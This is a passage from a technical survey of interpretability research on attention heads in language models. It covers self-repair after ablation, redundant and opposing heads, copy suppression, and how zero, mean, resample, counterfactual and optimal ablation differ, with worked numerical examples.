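Some self-repair happens without any later head or MLP changing its output. In Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP in each layer run in parallel, so only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after the last layer's heads. Rushing and Nanda found that the model still appeared to compensate for the removal of many of these heads.

The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the vector's length. Let $r$ be the final vector, $w$ the direction that raises the correct token's logit, and $\Delta a$ the change in the ablated head's output. If $S'$ is the new divisor, the logits before and after the ablation are

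$$\text{logit} = \frac{r \cdot w}{S}, \qquad \text{logit}' = \frac{(r + \Delta a)\cdot w}{S'}$$

Subtracting the first from the second, and writing $\Delta\text{DE}$ for $\Delta a \cdot w / S$, gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

The output of a head that supports the answer usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the vector. The model then divides what remains by $S'$, which is smaller than $S$. The first term is the resulting increase in the existing logit.

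Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, a 2 percent change in length. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so self-repair offsets 0.19, more than a third of the head's contribution.

This rescaling matters much less when the measure compares two answers. If a rival token has a logit of 9 and the head contributes nothing to it, then after the ablation the correct token's logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69 and the rival's is 1.02 × 9 = 9.18. The lead falls from 1 to 0.51, a drop of 0.49, which is almost the full 0.5 that the head contributed. Apart from any fixed bias, the final normalisation multiplies every logit by the same positive number, so it can't change which token comes first. It can make a head look unimportant when the measure is a single logit, but it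 can't restore few-shot accuracy lost through the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. Elsewhere they describe the figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. In their example, 30 percent of the direct effect would be 0.15 nats, or half of all the repair, whereas 30 percent of the repair would be 0.09 nats. They limited the estimate for each token to between 0 and 100 percent because the raw ratios were often extreme. They advise treating the number as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement.

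### Whether anything switches on

Some evidence suggests that self-repair can occur because removing a head also removes a response that was counteracting it, not because an idle component becomes active, as the term "backup" implies. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons in the last MLP layer often accounted for much of the repair, and that many of these neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit in the intact model. If a head adds 1 nat to that logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction. The logit then falls by only 0.3, which gives a self-repair of 0.7 even though no other component has started doing what the head did.

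Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair in general works like this. An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that always responds in proportion to its input. They therefore removed the signal gradually. They tested four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They moved these neurons step by step from their normal values towards their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer.

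The contributions of most later units changed along a roughly straight line as the signal weakened. A component that switched on after a failure would instead contribute the same amount at first and then suddenly more. Of 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those supported the answer more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the results at settings between them fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's name-copying circuit.

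The study covered one simple task, and mostly single neurons instead of whole heads, so it is not yet a general account of self-repair. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the response it checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The study's figure may be lower partly because it measured the gap between true and false answers, which rescaling affects very little.

Self-repair also involves more than weaker opposition. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) splits it into weaker opposition, larger positive contributions from other components, and normalisation. With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, the larger positive contributions supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 nats of repair. With 20 or more removed, they supplied at least twice as much as the weaker opposition did. These results could still fit Ahmad and colleagues' straight lines, since a component that already supports the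 answer can support it more as another signal weakens.

### Redundant induction heads

Induction heads can also duplicate one another without any self-repair. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) showed this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using a small network trained on a few-shot task. Each prompt contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image of one of the two characters, for which the network had to give the matching label. The labels were assigned at random in every prompt, so the network could succeed only by looking back at the examples. It reached 99.99 percent accuracy.

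The network had two attention layers and no MLPs, and all eight heads in its second layer showed some induction behaviour. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only 1 or 2 percentage points, and removing any other had almost no visible effect. From these ablations alone, seven of the eight heads would seem irrelevant.

Singh and colleagues then removed all but one of the second-layer heads. The strongest head reached about 98 percent accuracy by itself, and several others also did well alone. Without the strongest head, the other seven together also reached about 98 percent. The heads' contributions therefore add up, and the full set gives the right label much more support than the network needs to choose it.

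The eight heads are a particularly clear case of heads working in parallel. They are all in the last layer, so none of them can change its output when another is removed. Ablation did not reveal them because accuracy was already close to its ceiling.

The first layer was redundant too. Each of its three previous-token heads was enough by itself to give at least one of the strongest induction heads above-chance accuracy. Several previous-token heads fed several induction heads, so removing one head didn't disable a whole circuit.

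To find out why the network had so many, Singh and colleagues used clamping, which fixes chosen activations at chosen values throughout training. They retrained the network once for each second-layer head, holding the other seven at zero from the start. Every head learned to solve the task alone, but more slowly than the full set did. The additional heads seem to speed up learning, even though the trained network can solve the task without most of them. The researchers also used clamping to supply one part of the induction circuit ready-made and watch the others develop. They concluded that the circuit's sudden appearance depends on three parts that form together: the previous-token step, the matching step and the copying step.

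### Why models compensate

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some activations to zero. This can encourage a model to learn more than one route to an answer. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout, and Singh and colleagues' network was also trained without it. McGrath and colleagues say that they disproved the hypothesis. Their result shows that dropout isn't required for self-repair, but dropout could still have encouraged the backup heads in GPT-2 small. They conjecture that training itself may sometimes break components, which would reward robustness in the same way.

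Rushing and Nanda discuss a different explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds an estimate of the answer, and each layer tends to reduce its remaining errors. For example, several heads may be able to copy a name, and the earliest one usually does. If that head is removed, the estimate still lacks a name, so a later head adds one.

Some of Rushing and Nanda's evidence supports this. The backup heads in GPT-2 small copy names in ordinary text, not only when the name movers are removed. They also began to copy names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. Other heads contributed less when their own output was added to their input, as if the work had already been done.

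Other evidence counts against the hypothesis, at least as a general explanation. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to be repaired. They suggest that some basic operations may be too fundamental, or too complicated, for several layers to attempt in turn. Gong and colleagues tested four kinds of head, including induction heads on repeated tokens, and found that heads whose importance grew after an ablation also tended to carry more of the repair. The average correlation was only 0.12, so this is weak evidence about how much repair induction heads receive.

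### How experimenters can allow for compensation

The most direct remedy is to remove heads in groups. If a group includes two parallel heads, neither can mask the effect of removing the other. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each set separately. But the experimenter has to know which heads to include. They also prove that measurements of a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model may not distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a component that does nothing.

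Their solution is to ablate every other head twice, first in the intact model and then after removing the name movers, and to rank the heads by how much their effect grows. On the name-copying task, this method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head about 94 percent of the time. The best score that used only the intact model reached 67 percent. When they instead began by removing three different heads whose loss did similar damage, the method's figure fell to about 40 percent, so its success depended on removing the name movers in particular and not on damage in general.

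Wang and colleagues propose a related test of whether a list of heads is complete. The experimenter removes the same listed heads from the full model and from a reduced model that contains only the heads on the list. If the full model then does much better, it must have another route that the list leaves out. Wang and colleagues' own list of 26 heads passed when they removed heads at random or one category at a time. But when they searched for the combinations that made the two models differ most, they found differences of as much as 3.09 nats, or 87 percent of the original logit difference.

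Freezing later components is another option. If the experimenter removes a head and holds every later head, MLP and normalisation factor at its value from the intact run, nothing can respond, and the change in the logits is the head's direct effect. Comparing this with an ordinary ablation helps to separate several possibilities:

| Direct effect | Total effect | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
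| 1.0 | 1.0 | The head acts straight on the answer and nothing compensates |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | Later components replace part of the head's contribution, or normally cancel part of it |
| 0 | 1.0 | The head acts through later components |
| 0 | 0 | The head is idle, or another head supplies the same information to later components |

Freezing has a serious drawback for studying the heads in this debate, because it also blocks their normal effects on later layers. Like direct logit attribution, it measures no effect for a previous-token head and probably underestimates the effect of function vector heads. Freezing only the components suspected of compensating, as Gong and colleagues did with the backup heads, is often more informative.

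### Compensation on few-shot tasks

Most of the evidence for self-repair comes from tasks other than few-shot learning. Wang and colleagues studied how models copy names, McGrath and colleagues studied how they recall facts, and Rushing and Nanda studied ordinary text. Ahmad and colleagues used true-or-false questions without solved examples. Singh and colleagues studied few-shot learning, but in a tiny network that had learned a single task. It is much less certain how much self-repair affects large language models on few-shot prompts.

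*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an experiment that removed between one and ten of the strongest induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B, with ten examples per prompt. The researchers inferred that the model can make up for the loss of some induction heads when the pattern in the examples depends on meaning. On tasks with surface patterns, such as repetition, removing three induction heads improved performance. The first result is consistent with self-repair, but performance would also hold up if other heads were already performing the same function, or if the removed heads had never mattered for those tasks. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing whether later components contributed more after the ablation.

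The same uncertainty affects Yin and Steinhardt's comparison. They removed up to 20 percent of all heads at a time, which should deal with most of the duplication among induction heads but doesn't rule out self-repair by the remaining heads. They also found that function vector heads tend to be in slightly deeper layers than induction heads. Function vector heads can therefore respond when induction heads are missing, but most induction heads come too early to respond to the loss of function vector heads. If the two types compensate for each other, the ablations would understate the importance of induction heads more than that of function vector heads.

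To test whether function vector heads make up for removed induction heads, an experimenter could remove the induction heads while holding the function vector heads at their outputs from the intact run. If accuracy falls further than when the function vector heads are free to change, those heads must have been compensating. If it falls less, the induction heads were probably supplying information that the function vector heads use.

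## Heads that push against the correct answer

Self-repair can hide the effect of removing a useful head. Removing several heads together can also have almost no effect if they push the answer in opposite directions. Suppose four heads change the lead of "small" over "large" by +0.9, +0.4, −0.7 and −0.6 nats. These effects add up to zero, so removing all four leaves the lead unchanged, although each head affects it.

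Ranking heads by the absolute size of their effects doesn't solve the problem, because it ignores the sign. The top three here would be the heads with effects of +0.9, −0.7 and −0.6. Removing all three would raise the lead by 0.4 nats, even though one of them is the model's most helpful head.

### Writers and cancellers

Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found this kind of balance in Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained four examples, each a pair of digits from 0 to 7 labeled A or B, followed by a query. The model had to infer the rule behind the labels. If 3,5 and 4,5 are labeled A but 1,2 and 2,3 are labeled B, the rule might be that pairs that sum to more than 7 get an A, so 6,3 would also get an A.

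The rules came from two families. In the hierarchical family, the label depends on whether the first digit is above 3, the second digit is above 3, the sum is above 7, or the two digits are equal. In the modular family, it depends on whether the sum is a multiple of 2, 3, 5 or 7. Wang measured the correct label's lead, which is its log-probability minus the other label's.

Wang first used direct logit attribution on 192 prompts to find 20 to 30 candidate heads in each of the six combinations of model and rule family. The next step used 200 pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules. For each candidate, Wang restored the head's direct contribution from the intact prompt in a run on the altered one, and divided the change in the lead by the whole difference between the two prompts:

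$$d_h = \text{average of } \frac{R_h^{\text{restored}} - R^{\text{altered}}}{R^{\text{intact}} - R^{\text{altered}}}$$

Here $R$ is the lead. If it is 1 on the intact prompt and −1 on the altered one, and restoring a head moves it from −1 to −0.8, the head scores 0.1. If the lead moves to −1.2 instead, the head scores −0.1. Heads that passed a significance test counted as writers if they scored at least 0.05 and as cancellers if they scored −0.05 or less. Wang then zero-ablated each group on 500 new prompts:

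| Rules and model | Lead: writers removed | Lead: cancellers removed | Lead: both removed | Accuracy: intact | Accuracy: cancellers removed | Accuracy: both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% | 57.6% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% | 45.6% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |
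| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% | 64.0% |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% | 38.6% |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% | 50.4% |

The first row shows the clearest case of cancellation. Removing the eight writers lowers the average lead by 0.25 nats, and removing the six cancellers raises it by 0.29. If the effects added up, removing all 14 heads would raise the lead by 0.04, but the measured change was 0.00. An experimenter who tested only the combined group would conclude that these heads didn't matter.

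The exact balance is partly luck. On five other random selections of prompts, removing both groups lowered the lead by 0.05 to 0.07 nats, and the lead fell by 0.17 when Wang replaced the heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros. The two groups had opposite effects in all six settings with both kinds of ablation, so that finding is more reliable than the exact balance.

Wang also listed the 20 heads with the largest absolute effects in each setting. For the hierarchical rules, these lists included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. For the modular rules, they included 16 of the 27 writers and 1 of the 13 cancellers. An experimenter who selected heads by absolute effect would therefore have unknowingly studied mostly opposing heads for the hierarchical rules and mostly supporting heads for the modular rules.

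### How far the accuracy gains go

Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six settings. But accuracy and the average lead don't always move together. In the 410M model with modular rules, removing both groups lowered the lead by 0.14 nats and raised accuracy by 8.4 points. Four invented prompts show how this can happen:

| Prompt | Lead before | Lead after |
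|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average lead | 0.925 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 100% |

The first prompt loses a full nat but its answer stays correct, while small gains on the last two prompts change their answers from wrong to right.

The intact models did poorly on these tasks, scoring between 54.6 and 60.8 percent, where random guessing between the two labels gives 50 percent. If every rule and every pair of digits is equally likely, a model that always gave the more common answer, that the rule's condition wasn't met, would be right about 61 percent of the time on the hierarchical rules and 71 percent on the modular ones. Wang doesn't report this baseline. All six intact models fall below it, and only two exceed it without their cancellers.

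Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model giving the more common label more often, not from following the rule better. Two results suggest that this is not the full explanation. Replacing a canceller's output with its average would preserve any constant preference for the rarer label, but this replacement still raised the lead by 0.09 to 0.29 nats. Wang also shuffled the value vectors among the positions that the strongest canceller in each setting attended to. This removed 52 to 83 percent of the head's direct contribution against the correct label, so the opposition depends largely on what the head reads from the prompt.

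The accuracy figures remain hard to interpret. Replacing the cancellers with their averages changed accuracy on the modular rules by only −0.2 to +2.8 points. Doing the same to the writers raised it by 4.0 to 8.8 points, although these heads supposedly support the right answer. Knowing how often each model answered A and B, before and after each ablation, would help show whether accuracy rose because the models followed the rules better.

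A head's role also depends on the task. In the 410M model, Wang removed the same groups on prompts about opposites and capital cities. Removing the hierarchical cancellers raised the correct answer's logit for capitals but lowered it by 1.56 nats for opposites, so the group supports the answer on that task. The three modular cancellers are all among the six hierarchical ones, and removing only those three changed the logit for opposites by 0.03. Most of the support must therefore depend on the other three heads.

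Despite the paper's title, Wang didn't select heads by the function vector score. That score is signed, so a head that lowers the correct answer's probability would get a negative score and miss the top 2 percent. Wang acknowledges that the overlap between the two selections is unknown. Wang's results therefore don't show that the function vector heads removed by Yin and Steinhardt included cancellers.

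### Opposition as calibration

Wang and colleagues (a different Wang) had already found two heads that push against the correct answer in GPT-2 small's name-copying circuit. When the right answer is "Anna", these negative name mover heads attend to "Anna" and lower its logit. The researchers speculated that this helps the model hedge, since a confident mistake produces a high loss.

Opposing heads also make a circuit harder to evaluate. In Wang and colleagues' full circuit, the correct answer's average lead differed from that in the whole model by 0.46 nats. In a simpler circuit without the negative heads and the backup heads, the difference was only 0.1. The simpler circuit seems better by this measure, perhaps because it omits both heads that oppose the correct answer and heads that support it, but knocking out further heads more easily revealed that it was incomplete.

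McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied how one of the two negative heads behaves on ordinary text and found that it mainly corrects excessive copying. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, such as "love" after "All's fair in love and", the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

To test this account, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression. Copy suppression alone accounted for 76.9 percent of the head's direct effect on the model's output probabilities. They also took the predictions the head improved and sampled from the 5 percent where its effect was greatest. Of that sample, 80 percent were cases of copy suppression.

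A head like this can be useful even if it usually opposes the right answer. Suppose a model gives a copied word a probability of 90 percent and one alternative 10 percent, but the copied word is right only 70 percent of the time. A head that lowers the copied word's logit by 1.35 nats brings its probability down to 70 percent:

| | Without the head | With the head |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when copying is right (70% of cases) | 0.11 | 0.36 |
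| Loss when copying is wrong (30% of cases) | 2.30 | 1.20 |
| Average loss | 0.76 | 0.61 |

The head makes the correct word less likely in most cases but still lowers the average loss. On a task where copying is always right, such as the one with Anna and Tom, ablation would measure only the head's harmful effect.

GPT-2 small was overconfident overall with this head and underconfident when the head's direct effect was removed. But McDougall and colleagues point out that better calibration could be a side effect rather than the reason such heads form. They may form because they suppress naive copying.

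Calibration alone wouldn't explain why removing Wang's cancellers changed which label the models ranked first. In the name-copying task, the negative heads reduce the top prediction's lead but don't change the prediction. But Wang's models often had little preference between A and B, so even mild hedging could have reversed some answers.

### Copying wrong labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied heads that lower accuracy by following the examples. They gave language models classification prompts with every example's label consistently swapped for a wrong one. In a sentiment task, every positive review might be labeled "negative". Averaged over 14 datasets, GPT-J's accuracy was 65.5 percent with correct labels and 37.4 percent with swapped ones.

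The damage occurred in the later layers. Zeroing all of GPT-J's attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy on the swapped prompts to 47.6 percent, while zeroing the MLPs in those layers left it at 38.0 percent. Halawi and colleagues then looked for what they call false induction heads, which attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the query and promote those labels even when they are wrong. They scored heads by their attention patterns on a toy dataset of vegetables, sports and animals, and chose the top five, about 1 percent of the total.

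Zeroing these five heads reduced the accuracy gap between correct and swapped prompts by an average of 38.9 percent, or about 11 points if the gap is 28 points. Accuracy with correct examples fell by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely helped on the swapped prompts. The selected heads also raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right label's, while the average difference for random sets was about zero.

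The benefit was less consistent when only half the examples had wrong labels. The gap shrank by 15 percent on average but widened on several of the 14 datasets, including Ethos (hate speech) and SICK (inference between sentences).

"Correct" means something different here than in Wang's experiment. Wang's correct label is the one the examples imply, so cancellers work against in-context learning. In Halawi and colleagues' prompts, the examples imply the false label, so a false induction head does what few-shot learning normally requires. Removing that head makes the model more truthful by making it follow its examples less.

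The same ability can be useful when the unusual rule is intended. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) compares false induction heads with heads that help a model learn off-by-one addition, in which every sum is one too high. It argues that in both cases the model computes the ordinary answer and then infers from the examples how to change it. Removing such heads could therefore make a model worse at learning legitimate but unfamiliar tasks.

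### Sorting heads with learned gates

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, propose a way to look for helpful and harmful heads together. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, where 0 removes the head and 1 leaves it intact. They keep the model's weights fixed and adjust all the gates together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

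The first term is the loss on the correct text $y$ after prompt $x$. In the second term, $\sigma^{-1}$ increases with the gate, so a positive $\lambda$ nudges the gates towards 1 and a negative $\lambda$ towards 0.

The second term is necessary because a gate can stay open simply because closing it makes no difference. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates once with each nudge, from the same starting point. A helpful head's gate should stay open even when the nudge is towards 0, and a harmful head's should stay closed even when it is towards 1. These invented gates show the three types:

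| Type of head | Gate when nudged towards 1 | Gate when nudged towards 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Interfering | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Irrelevant | 0.96 | 0.03 |

They applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, commonsense and syntax tasks. As expected, ablating facilitating heads lowered the log-probability of the correct text, ablating interfering heads raised it, and ablating irrelevant heads hardly changed it.

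The labels were much less stable when Nam and colleagues repeated the fit with ten random seeds. Depending on the model and task, 14 to 59 percent of heads were labeled as interfering in at least one fit, but no more than 1.3 percent were labeled that way in all ten. Nam and colleagues take this variation as evidence that a head's role depends on which other heads are active, though some of it could be noise in the fitting.

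The calibration example shows how this could happen. One suppressing head lowered the average loss from 0.76 to 0.61. If a second head lowered the copied word's logit by another 1.35 nats, the loss would rise to 0.82, which is worse than with neither head. Either head helps on its own, but adding the other raises the loss, so one fit might keep only the first head and another only the second. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) uses the same three categories to study confident errors, where this dependence could matter too.

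Nam and colleagues also used gates to separate the ability to learn from examples from the ability to follow instructions. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they fitted gates that disrupted performance on five tasks when the prompt gave ten examples, but preserved it when the prompt gave an instruction and one example. They then tested the gates on a sixth task, trying six tasks in this role. Accuracy with ten examples fell to zero, while accuracy with instructions held up well for three of the six. For turning singular words into plurals, accuracy with instructions fell from 98 to 21 percent, so the two abilities probably share some heads.

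### What an improvement after ablation means

If removing some heads improves performance, their outputs were lowering the score on those prompts, given what replaced those outputs and which other heads were present. An experimenter would need to test the heads on other inputs, including ordinary text, before calling them harmful in general. The improvement may also be specific to the measure. For example, the token-loss difference rose when an ablation harmed early predictions more than late ones.

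The induction score measures only where a head attends, so it should also be high for some heads that push against the correct answer. Olsson and colleagues noticed heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and then suppress the token that followed it. These anti-induction heads attend to the same place as induction heads. McDougall and colleagues found that their copy-suppressing head was also the strongest anti-induction head in GPT-2 small.

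A list of top induction heads may therefore contain heads with opposite effects. On the opposites prompt, copying "cold" or "short" is always wrong, so induction heads could lower accuracy while anti-induction heads raise it. Removing both might change accuracy very little, which could partly explain the small effects Yin and Steinhardt found when they removed induction heads. They could check this by separating the heads that raise the logits of the tokens they attend to from the heads that lower them, then ablating each group on its own.

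## What replaces the removed head's output

Ablating a head replaces its output with something else, even if that is a vector of zeros, and the later layers receive the replacement as input. An ablation therefore compares the head's normal output with one particular replacement, and the same head can look important with one replacement and unimportant with another. In Wang's smallest Pythia model, for example, removing the writers and cancellers together lowered the correct label's lead with mean ablation but not with zero ablation.

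### Five replacements

A removal test that uses a head's output on an altered prompt is a counterfactual ablation. The other common methods make the same comparison with a different replacement, $r$:

| Method | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $r = 0$ |
| Mean ablation | $r = \mathbb{E}_{p' \sim D}\,[a_h(p')]$ |
| Resample ablation | $r = a_h(p')$, for a prompt $p'$ drawn at random from $D$ |
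| Counterfactual ablation | $r = a_h(\tilde p)$, for an altered version $\tilde p$ of the current prompt |
| Optimal ablation | $r = \arg\min_a \, g(a)$, where $g(a)$ is the average loss with the constant $a$ in place |

$D$ is a reference set of prompts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduces the last method in the table and calls a method "total" if its replacement doesn't depend on the current prompt. All the methods here are total except counterfactual ablation, which uses the head's output on an altered prompt. The altered prompt shares most of its words with the original, so that output may still carry useful information about the original.

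### A head that writes almost the same thing every time

Zero ablation and mean ablation differ most for a head whose output hardly changes from prompt to prompt. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of heads in models trained to reason, split a head's output into its average and a part that varies with the prompt:

$$a_h(p) = \mu_h + \delta_h(p)$$

Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation keeps $\mu_h$ and removes only $\delta_h(p)$.

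Suppose a head raises the logits of adjectives on every prompt, which stops the model from answering an opposites prompt with a comma. The table shows the right answer's logit minus the comma's, in nats, on four prompts. The numbers are invented and assume that the later layers' outputs stay the same when the head's output is replaced.

| Query | Head: constant part | Head: varying part | Rest of the model | Lead: intact | Lead: zero ablation | Lead: mean ablation |
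|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "big" | 3.0 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 2.2 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| "hot" | 3.0 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 2.0 | −0.8 | 2.2 |
| "early" | 3.0 | 0.1 | −1.2 | 1.9 | −1.2 | 1.8 |
| "wet" | 3.0 | −0.1 | −1.0 | 1.9 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average | 3.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

Zero ablation lowers the average lead by 3 nats and accuracy from 100 percent to 0, so the head looks vital. But it looks nearly irrelevant under mean ablation, which changes no lead by more than 0.2 nats and leaves accuracy at 100 percent.

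Both results are correct, but the two methods test different things. Zero ablation tests whether the model can perform the task without any output from the head, while mean ablation tests whether the model needs that output to vary from prompt to prompt.

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, explain that zero ablation is equivalent to deleting the head from the model, and mean ablation to replacing it with a fixed vector. In GPT-2 small, a head has about 197,000 weights and the fixed vector would have 768 entries. An engineer who wanted a smaller model could replace the imaginary head with a fixed vector with almost no loss of performance, but couldn't delete the head outright.

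Mean ablation is usually the relevant test for research on in-context learning, because it removes only the variation in a head's output, and the part that never changes can't carry information from the examples.

### Lost information and disruption

Later layers received the imaginary head's constant as part of their input throughout training, so their weights suit inputs that contain it. Removing the constant gives them inputs that never occurred in training, and it can also change how the final normalisation scales the logits. Researchers call this the off-distribution problem. A fall in accuracy after an ablation may reflect lost information, disruption caused by the replacement, or both.

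Park and colleagues zeroed about five to ten heads at a time in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. When they chose heads from a circuit for trivia questions, the model scored 0 on all four of their mathematics and science benchmarks. One of these, GPQA, is a multiple-choice test on which guessing would earn some points, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Perhaps those heads do something that every answer requires, or perhaps the zeros disrupted later layers. Zero ablation alone can't distinguish these explanations.

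Li and Janson describe the two kinds of harm as deletion and spoofing. In deletion, the model loses information about the prompt. In spoofing, the replacement inserts false information, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one. The false information can also conflict with what other heads supply, creating a combination that no training text produced.

Almost any change to a head's output is off-distribution in a strict sense, because the model's other activations nearly determine what that output should be. An unusual combination of activations does no harm if later layers respond to it as they would to the original. But a replacement taken from a real prompt can do a lot of harm if it pushes the model toward the wrong answer.

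Training the model with dropout can make zero a neutral replacement, because the model learns to treat zeros as a sign that a component is missing. But dropout changes the model under study, and Li and Janson expect it to encourage redundancy, which would make individual heads harder to assess.

### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson's own solution is to search for the constant that does the least damage. They measure damage by how far the ablated model's predictions move from the intact model's. If $P$ gives the intact model's probabilities and $Q$ the ablated model's, the loss on a prompt is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

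$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The function $g(a)$ is the average loss over the prompts in $D$ when the constant $a$ replaces the head's output.

The best constant needn't be zero or the mean. Suppose half of a set of film reviews are positive and half are negative, and the intact model gives the right label a probability of 90 percent. One head supplies all the information about the right label by writing 0 for a negative review and 2 for a positive one. Later layers give "positive" a probability of 10 percent when they receive 0, 50 percent when they receive 0.5, and 90 percent when they receive 1 or more.

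| Method | Replacement | Probability of "positive" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 10% | 0.88 |
| Mean ablation | 1 | 90% | 0.88 |
| Resample ablation | 0 or 2 at random | 10% or 90% | 0.88 |
| Optimal ablation | 0.5 | 50% | 0.37 |

None of the replacements depends on the review, so the model loses the same information each time. With the optimal constant, its predictions become uncertain, which raises the loss by 0.37 nats. With the other replacements, its predictions are confident but wrong for about half of the reviews, which adds another 0.51 nats. Accuracy wouldn't reveal this difference, because a model that can't tell the reviews apart gets about half of them right whether or not its predictions are confident.

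Li and Janson prove that no total ablation can have a lower average loss than the optimal constant. If a method draws its replacement $r$ at random, independently of the prompt, its average loss is the average of $g(r)$ over the values it draws. An average can't be lower than the smallest possible value:

$$\mathbb{E}_r\,[g(r)] \;\ge\; \min_a\, g(a)$$

The optimal constant also contains no information about the prompt. Li and Janson conclude that any extra loss under another total method must come from spoofing rather than lost information. No formula gives the optimal constant, so they start from the head's mean output and improve it by gradient descent. The mean would already be optimal if later computation were linear and the loss were a squared distance, but neither is true of a language model.

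They compared the methods on GPT-2 small's name-completion task, ablating each of the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers in turn:

| Method | Average loss | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
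| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Li and Janson argue that disruption accounts for about 89 percent of the zero-ablation loss for the median component, and about two thirds of the mean-ablation loss. Zero ablation also ranked the components least like counterfactual ablation, which they consider the best of the older methods when suitable pairs of prompts exist. They count optimal ablation's higher correlation with counterfactual ablation in its favour. But counterfactual ablation's average loss was more than eight times that of optimal ablation, although the two losses were close for the median component, so the methods must give very different losses for some components.

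The differences were also large when Li and Janson ablated most of the model. They searched for circuits that kept 1,000 of the model's more than 32,000 connections between components, and ablated the rest. With optimal ablation, the best circuit's loss was 32 percent lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62 percent lower than with mean ablation and 88 percent lower than with resample ablation. An experimenter who used resample ablation would therefore have concluded that small circuits explain much less of the behaviour.

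Optimal ablation looks for a neutral constant to replace a head's output, but there may not be one if the head always conveys strong, exact information. The search could also find a constant that activates a mechanism the intact model doesn't use for the task. Li and Janson think this unlikely on complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. But Wang and colleagues found backup heads in this same model and task, so spare mechanisms may be more common than Li and Janson assume.

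The loss measures distance from the intact model's predictions, so any change in the predictions counts as damage, even one that makes the answers more accurate. Removing a head that makes the correct answer less likely would therefore increase the loss.

### Rankings that survive the choice and rankings that don't

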